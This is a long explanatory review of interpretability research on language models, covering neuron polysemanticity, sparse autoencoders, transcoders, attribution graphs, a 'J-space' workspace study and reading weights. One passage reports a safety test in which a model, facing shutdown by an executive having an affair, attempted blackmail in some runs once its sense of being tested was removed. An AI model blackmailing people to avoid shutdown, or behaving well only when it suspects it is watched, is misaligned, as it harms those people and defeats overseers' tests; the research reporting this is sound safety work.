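The experiments with size are the essay's best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, because the two explanations predict different results. The small versions merged similar concepts, which isn't possible in the toy example. Opera, tractors and chess have nothing in common, so a network short of space must either overlap them or drop one, whereas a network that has to recognise many kinds of car can merge them. But Cammarata's own team judged which neurons were interpretable, and an image classifier has a much narrower task than a language model.

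### How a neuron's range grows

Cammarata explains most neurons that still look polysemantic by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, then to something related to that. In one language model, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

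The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote before watching neurons change during training. Cammarata has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons. These neurons also came to respond to related things, step by step.

Under this account, researchers can trace how a neuron acquired its several uses, whereas under superposition the combination would be arbitrary. The account would be easy to defend after the fact, since people can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things, but researchers can check it against versions of the model saved during training. If "do it yourself" activated the neuron before "diy" did, the proposed order would be wrong.

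### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's figures for language models come mainly from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in recent models like this one have two sets of input weights. The program calculates one sum with each set, passes the first sum through a smooth version of ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the second sum. If the first sum is 2, SiLU gives about 1.8. The activation is then about 5.3 if the second sum is 3, and about −5.3 if it is −3.

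The program multiplies the neuron's output weights by this activation, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds. A neuron can therefore serve one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Each sign of the activation is called a neuron pole, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately.

In Cammarata's preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had a single main job, though many of these also had minor, related uses. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of weights.

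Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, because they depend on the cutoff below which the auditor ignores an activation. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it stands for several related concepts rather than one if weak activations count. Among the neurons Cammarata studied more closely, about 97% didn't combine unrelated things when only strong activations counted, but these samples were small. Cammarata calls the whole essay a "working hypothesis" and included an overall figure only because early readers wanted one.

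The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 can't show how much more interpretable language models became, because the two audits covered different models, used different tools and measured different things. In 2023, a description counted only if it predicted activations well, while Cammarata's estimate depends on judging whether a pole's activations belong together. The InceptionV1 experiments better isolate the effect of a model's design, because they changed the design but kept the size and training data the same.

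### What counts as one job?

Some disagreements about these numbers come from differing definitions, so more measurements wouldn't settle them. If a neuron responds to similar idioms in two languages, one researcher might count that as one job and another as two. Cammarata thinks this choice matters little and that understanding why the neuron responds to both is more important.

The answer can also depend on whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by those prompts, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. An earlier automated description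 of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a research programme run by Anthropic, therefore studied what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same stored vector, so its output can vary only in size and sign. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This result is about facts, and it answers a narrower question than whether each neuron stands for one concept. The "John" neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once, yet someone who sees it become active still can't tell whether the text is about hacking or the Bible.

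*NeuronScope* (2026) instead treats many neurons as having several meanings. Its system of AI agents splits a neuron's activity into separate parts, describes each one, and revises the descriptions when they don't match the activations. In three open models, these descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than descriptions written in one attempt. So even if a neuron responds mainly to one concept, a single short description may leave out some of what it responds to.

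Even if each neuron stands for one concept, a concept may not have its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model might therefore produce "Paris" using separate neurons for France, capital cities and French place names, without any neuron for the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

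### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper promised in Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Grouping activations by their causes and effects avoided some of the problems of definition. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

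They also tested whether weak activations matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This gives researchers a reason to focus on strong activations, as Cammarata did in the audit.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. According to one description, a neuron responds to the percent sign in phrases such as "the 1%" when the text is about inequality. Given only such a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because it compared passages that activate the neuron with random text. Even the vague description "about ships" would usually separate passages about the *Titanic* from random ones.

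A harder test was to predict a neuron's activation on each token from the description. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its real activations with the predicted ones. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired, so the descriptions capture much of what these neurons do, but not all of it. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

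In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons that seemed to respond to harmful text and tested them as detectors. The detectors generally worked better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Factual objections

Several researchers responded in an *MIT Technology Review* article before the companion paper came out, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand. Cammarata agreed that some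 people had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The companion paper answers part of Potts's criticism by reporting measurements, whereas the essay often relied on impressions. His other point still applies, because a model whose neurons are individually easy to interpret can still be very hard to understand if it uses too many of them at once.

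In November 2025, the research group Transluce showed that a small set of neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a task. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the companion paper's test to 23 open models. It measured the share of neurons a model has to keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only from 121,000 to 170,000.

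Two details in the same study make the companion paper's result look less striking. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If you count that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The study also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and thinks the result might differ there.

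These counts don't show how many roles a neuron has. A model could use 286,000 neurons on one token even if each had a single clear role. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to label neurons and test Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

Another factual question is whether a neuron does the same thing on unfamiliar text. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of mechanistic interpretability is to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. Researchers usually learn what a neuron does from a collection of texts, so they can miss anything it does only on other texts. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode was rare but did occur in the texts studied. The extra neuron in the altered six-weight network described earlier responds only when x1 is above 100, so it would appear to do nothing in tests on smaller numbers.

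Combinations of neurons may also be more informative than single ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's argument about outdated designs may apply to it too, but checking that would require retraining it.

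### Superposition outside the neurons

Neurons could have clear functions even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and all of them add their output to a stream with 12,288 dimensions, which is 384 neurons per dimension. Unless most neurons repeat each other, their output directions have to overlap.

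In the opera example, if the two dimensions are the residual stream, the three readings with ReLU are three neurons. The stream is in superposition, but each neuron responds to only one concept. ReLU helps by removing the negative values that the overlap causes, as long as the concepts don't occur together.

Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into components, they found fewer active components than neurons in the hidden layers. If each neuron combined several unrelated mechanisms, one would expect more components than neurons.

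Researchers at Anthropic still consider neurons polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) state that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. This is a factual disagreement with the essay. But they also describe a problem that would remain even if every neuron had one job. To find out how one neuron affects a later one, a researcher can take the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Because directions in the residual stream overlap, the result can be large even for two neurons that are never active on the same text. Someone reading only the weights file would see a strong connection that the model never uses.

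## How are concepts read from the activity a prompt produces?

Most published findings about concepts in language models concern activations. Researchers have usually found concept directions in them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on those activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and save the residual stream at one layer, which gives a vector x for each token. The autoencoder rewrites each x as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than x has numbers, so the autoencoder can separate concepts that overlap because of superposition.

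To encode x, the program multiplies it by one row of stored numbers for each dictionary entry, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. This gives a list of strengths, f, one per entry. To decode, it multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives x', an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x' = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make this quantity as small as possible:

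‖x − x'‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the original vector and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x by combining thousands of entries that mean nothing individually. The penalty keeps most entries at zero, because using an entry is only worthwhile if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

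Suppose the dictionary contains the earlier directions for opera (1, 0), tractors (−0.5, 0.87) and chess (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder uses the same numbers and no biases. For x = (2, 0.2), the three dot products are 2, −0.83 and −1.17, so only opera stays active. The approximation is (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the total is 0.24.

But an opera strength of 1.95 would give a slightly lower total, 0.2375. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate how strongly a concept is present. Newer designs reduce this problem by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest entries, or by setting any entry below a learned threshold to zero.

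The difference between x and x' is the reconstruction error. It may be noise, but may also contain concepts the dictionary lacks. When researchers replace x with x' in the rest of the computation, the model's predictions usually get worse, so the model uses at least some of what the autoencoder leaves out.

### Naming a direction and testing the name

The autoencoder isn't given a list of concepts to find, so its entries have numbers instead of names. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic name them. They read passages that activate an entry strongly and some that activate it weakly, and check which tokens its direction makes more likely. Entries in early layers often respond to a particular word, and entries in late layers often make a particular word more likely. Those in between tend to be more abstract and take more work to name.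 A language model can suggest names, but the researchers generally found human ones more reliable.

A sensible name for a direction is weak evidence, since Heap and colleagues got equally good descriptions from networks with random weights. Steering is a better test. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs; a positive multiple strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers did this with an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they set the entry to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. That result fits the name "Golden Gate Bridge" much better than "tourist attractions".

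However, no ordinary text activates the entry that strongly. The experiment shows how the direction can affect the output, but its effect at normal strength may be different.

### One concept, several entries

The size of the dictionary, which researchers choose, affects which concepts they find. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries for the same model had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. When a larger dictionary divides a concept among several entries like this, it is called feature splitting.

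The sparsity penalty favors using one entry for a combination of concepts over using a separate entry for each. Suppose an activation contains Texas at strength 3 and law at strength 4, in directions at right angles to each other. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. A single entry for Texas law, pointing in the combined direction, reproduces the activation equally well at strength 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so its penalty is only 5λ. If the combination is common enough, a larger dictionary will tend to use one of its extra entries for it.

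In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in Claude 3.5 Haiku an entry for law and government in Texas. It was active even when the prompt asked only about the state's capital.

Splitting can reveal real distinctions, such as the three kinds of base64. But it also means that counting entries doesn't give the number of concepts in a model, and that switching off "Texas" may leave "Texas law" on. Ameisen and colleagues grouped entries with similar roles by hand. They also tried automatic methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

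### When a simpler probe does better

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder entries could match the probe on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

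Reconstruction error and feature splitting could both produce this result. A classifier given only the entries can't use anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If harmful intent is split among many narrow entries, a classifier that uses only a few of them may miss a new kind of request.

A probe needs labelled examples, though, so researchers have to know what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. The DeepMind result is consistent with this, because the team knew in advance that it wanted to detect harmful intent. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, still calls sparse autoencoders "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Anthropic continues to develop them and presents a new variant in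 its June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

### From a list of concepts to a chain of causes

A sparse autoencoder shows which concepts are in the residual stream at one layer, but not how the model produced them. To study how, Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder reads the input to a hidden layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output, using a few active entries in place of the neurons. Training minimises the squared difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's, plus a sparsity penalty. In their cross-layer version, an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

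They preferred these entries to neurons because the entries scored better on automated interpretability tests, even when they counted only strong neuron activations. Cammarata's later audits of different models are more favourable to neurons.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million entries, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best transcoder on a small 18-layer model. Errors also build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the input to the next. When the researchers replaced all the hidden layers of the small model with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident.

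To study a single prompt, researchers add back the exact difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, so the corrected version gives the same answer as the original model. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size shows how much of the calculation the transcoder's entries fail to explain.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which active entries contributed to which others and to the answer. An entry's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them on that prompt. If a Texas entry has a strength of 4 and its connection to an entry that promotes "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the Texas entry contributes 2. The sum of all the contributions to an entry determines whether it becomes active.

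A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the entries and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of entries and tens of thousands of connections, so people group entries to simplify it further.

The contributions add up this neatly only because the researchers fix the attention shares at their values from the original run. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head drew on the earlier token. In one example, the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mattered mainly through its effect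 on attention. Explaining the attention shares requires a separate study of W_Q and W_K, the matrices that determine them.

A cross-layer transcoder can also make the calculation look simpler than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen entries. The cross-layer version reduced them to entries in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark entries reinforce each other from layer to layer, as they may do in the real model.

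### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, entries for Dallas activate entries for Texas. Entries for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas entries to promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that works alongside the two steps.

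A graph describes the transcoder, not the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing the original model's activations. They had named and grouped the entries before measuring the effects. Suppressing the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the entries that promote capitals made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

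They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the entries for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the entries for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two steps, because the graph predicted this particular wrong answer, and there would be no reason to expect it if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, although some required stronger changes.

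Other cases match the graph less closely. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When they suppressed the entries for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the entries for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to.

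The correlation between predicted and measured effects across many pairs of entries was 0.72, so the graphs are informative but far from exact.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The figure is their own judgement about one model in 2025, and it doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model.

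### Using the vocabulary as the dictionary

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Its method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, without learning a dictionary. Increasing the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to produce "spider", immediately or later in the text.

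To find these directions, they calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the matrix of these effects, called a Jacobian, over positions and 1,000 prompts to find the typical effect of a change rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying an activation by the average matrix and then by the unembedding gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

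Lv and colleagues used a similar method, without the Jacobian, to convert GPT-2's vectors to token probabilities after each layer. Including the Jacobian gives readable results in earlier layers, where the vectors are less similar to those at the end of the model.

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. They compare it to the global workspace, which, according to a theory in neuroscience, makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain at once. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

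One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The reading in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet and Opus and 54% in Haiku.

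Swapping the unspoken step, here the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, before the answer had formed. This suggests that swapping the animals doesn't change the answer merely because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction. If that were the reason, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The same direction can also affect different kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had a separate copy of the country for each question, the change should have affected at most one answer. But in a wider test of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the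 strength of the swaps. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words.

### A small part of the activity

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so it could be a minor by-product of calculations elsewhere. To check, Gurnee and colleagues took activation patterns for steps the model did not write out, found without using the J-space, and split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part produced it on 28%, and on only 6% when they prevented the swap from changing the relevant part of the J-space in later layers.

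Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readings for all these tasks, including the continuation, which didn't depend on it.

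They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements was almost unaffected. On summaries and translations, Sonnet did worse than an unaltered Haiku. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the written steps held some of the information it would otherwise have carried in the J-space.

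In a safety test, Sonnet acted as an email assistant and found out that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it wrote anything, the concepts read from its activity included "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

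They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda's review is more cautious about this experiment, because removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the related words, and what it writes affects what it does next.

### Outside checks and objections

Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation and repeated parts of it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the finding that English words appear as intermediate steps when the model works in another language. On two-step facts, changing the answer directly always worked better than changing the unspoken step, perhaps because their questions were too easy to require two steps. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

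Their new finding was that the readings of ambiguous sentences often included Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". In an example they chose for illustration, Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but praised the egg's nutritional value when they suppressed those tokens' directions. Nanda calls these results preliminary, since steering may simply have damaged the model.

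Nanda accepts that the method finds a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. The method takes less compute than a sparse autoencoder and is easier to set up, but it can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens. Nanda would mainly use it to suggest explanations, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

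Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, objects that the method defines the J-space by its effect on what the model outputs, so it is unsurprising that the J-space affects what the model reports. This is a good objection to treating those reports as independent evidence for a workspace. It is weaker against the spider experiment, because the definition doesn't guarantee that an unspoken word will change a calculation in the predicted way.

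Hoel also questions the claim that the J-space occupies a distinct range of middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they chose the boundary between this range and the final layers partly after seeing the results. Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that didn't show the sharp divisions found in Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda's team found less clear divisions in Qwen. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, nevertheless describe "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

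The researchers list several other limits. A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense to them. The first third of the layers gives almost no readable results, and they don't know whether the J-space is empty there or the method fails to read it.

### What the texts leave out

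An attribution graph covers one prompt, and researchers learn and name dictionary entries from a collection of texts. If none of those texts activates a mechanism, the dictionary may not include it. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on inputs that never activate the extra neuron in the altered six-weight network could reproduce all the neurons' activations on those inputs perfectly without an entry for that neuron. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show how well the dictionary would work on untested inputs.

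These methods also don't directly describe the calculation in the weights. A transcoder has its own weights, and it may produce the same output as the original hidden layers in a different way. One experiment in the J-space work comes closer, by passing individual directions through the hidden layers without any text. The middle layers amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But the researchers had needed 1,000 prompts to find the J-space directions.

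Ameisen and colleagues also calculated fixed connections between transcoder entries to try to describe how the entries interact across all prompts. For an entry that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to entries with no clear relation to games. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem for neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues weighted the connections by how strongly the entries were active together on real text, many more of the top connections made sense, but the results then depended on the texts they used.

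## What can be read from the weights without running the model?

Researchers can learn some things from a model file alone, such as which attention heads turn the name of a country into the name of its capital. They do this by multiplying stored matrices together and looking for patterns in the result, and rarely by reading individual numbers.

### Why a single number usually means nothing

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the embedding of "France" is (1, 0), and a later layer reads from the stream with a row of weights (2, 0). The dot product is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees changes the embedding to (0, 1) and the row to (0, 2). Every number in the two vectors is now different, but the dot product is still 2, so the layer gets the same value as before.

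Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer would behave exactly as before if its whole residual stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it. So the seventh number in the embedding of "France" has no meaning on its own, because an equivalent model could have a different number there.

Neurons are an exception. Suppose the sums in two neurons are 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. Rotating the sums by 90 degrees first would make them 1 and 3, which ReLU would leave unchanged. Rotating back would then give 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0, so the rotation changes what the layer computes. The neurons can still be reordered, as long as each keeps its own weights, or rescaled as in the earlier six-weight example. Neither change mixes one neuron with another. This is why it makes sense to ask what a neuron stands for, but not what the seventh number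 of the residual stream stands for.

The product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights also stays the same under the rotation. The rotations of the two matrices cancel out, as they did in the example, where the 2 came from multiplying a row that reads from the stream by a vector that enters it. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights", because they describe how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one adds.

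### What an attention head looks for and what it copies

An attention head's four matrices affect the output only through two products. The query-key product, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which tokens attend to which. The output-value product, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Doubling every number in W_V and halving every number in W_O leaves the output-value product unchanged, so the head does the same thing.

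Multiplying each product on both sides by the embedding or unembedding matrix gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the query-key table, the entry for "at" and "keep" shows how strongly "at" attends to an earlier "keep". In the output-value table, the entry for "keep" and "bay" shows how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "bay" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues made these tables for small models with one layer of attention heads and no hidden layers. One head had learned to continue "Israel … K" with "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. In one of the models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning they made a token more likely if it had already appeared in the text.

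The tables also reveal mistakes. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value table makes "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". But the output-value table doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in the weights.

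The tables account for everything the heads do in a model this simple, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. They know how it works, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

In a larger model, a head in the tenth layer receives embeddings plus everything the previous nine layers have added, so a table made from embeddings alone might not describe what it does. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested this on six models with up to 70 billion weights. They calculated output-value tables for all the heads, whereas Lv and colleagues had needed prompts to find out which head of GPT-2 to examine.

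They then looked up pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as France and Paris for countries and capitals. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right answer was among the highest-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. The right answer had to be in the top ten for most relations, or the top 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. The 15% threshold is low, but they chose it after comparing the heads with ones that had random weights.

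Checking these readings did require running the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores from the tables and what the heads added on real prompts was 0.85 for capitals, but only about 0.5 for matching products to companies. For the last letter of a word, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. A head may therefore do different things in different contexts, which a fixed table can't show.

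The best evidence came from switching heads off. In one model, switching off the heads that the tables had picked out lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it only to 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. The damage was less specific for some other relations. Switching off the heads for comparatives, such as "bigger" for "big", also lowered accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

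Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe what each head does from the strongest entries in its table. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head mapped units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year".

### Hidden layers as patterns and responses

A neuron's input weights act as a pattern, and the neuron is most active when the residual stream points in a similar direction. Its output weights determine its response. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call these the neuron's key and value, which are different from the keys and values in attention.

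Researchers read a response as words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final vector. This is called projection onto the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron's output weights are (2, 1), and the unembedding has the rows (1, 1) for "tea", (1, 0.8) for "coffee" and (−1, 0.5) for "car". The scores are 3 for "tea", 2.8 for "coffee" and −1.5 for "car", so the neuron promotes hot drinks. Rotating the residual stream would rotate both the output weights and the unembedding, so the scores would stay the same.

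Geva and colleagues used this method on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they found the training text that activated it most strongly and checked whether the next token in that text was the one the neuron promoted most. The tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers, but in later layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. One of the clearest cases was a neuron that promoted "each". The next word was "each" in 68% of the 50 texts that activated this neuron most, such as "when bees and wasps resemble".

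The researchers found the patterns by running the model on all its training text, not by reading the weights. People then looked at the passages that most activated each of 160 neurons. Every neuron had at least one recognisable pattern, such as television programmes or a range of times like "between 3 pm and 7".

A neuron may promote a concept rather than one particular word. For *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had graduate students look for themes among the 30 tokens that each neuron promoted most. One neuron in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Across 120 neurons, 37% of the top tokens fitted some theme.

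People can find themes in almost any list of words, so the researchers also gave the students lists made from random vectors, where 16% of tokens fitted a theme. Some themes were grammatical or consisted of common function words. For themes based on meaning, the gap was wider, at 25% of tokens for real neurons and 4% for random vectors. The weights of GPT-2's hidden layers therefore contain readable concepts, but most of the top tokens didn't fit any of them.

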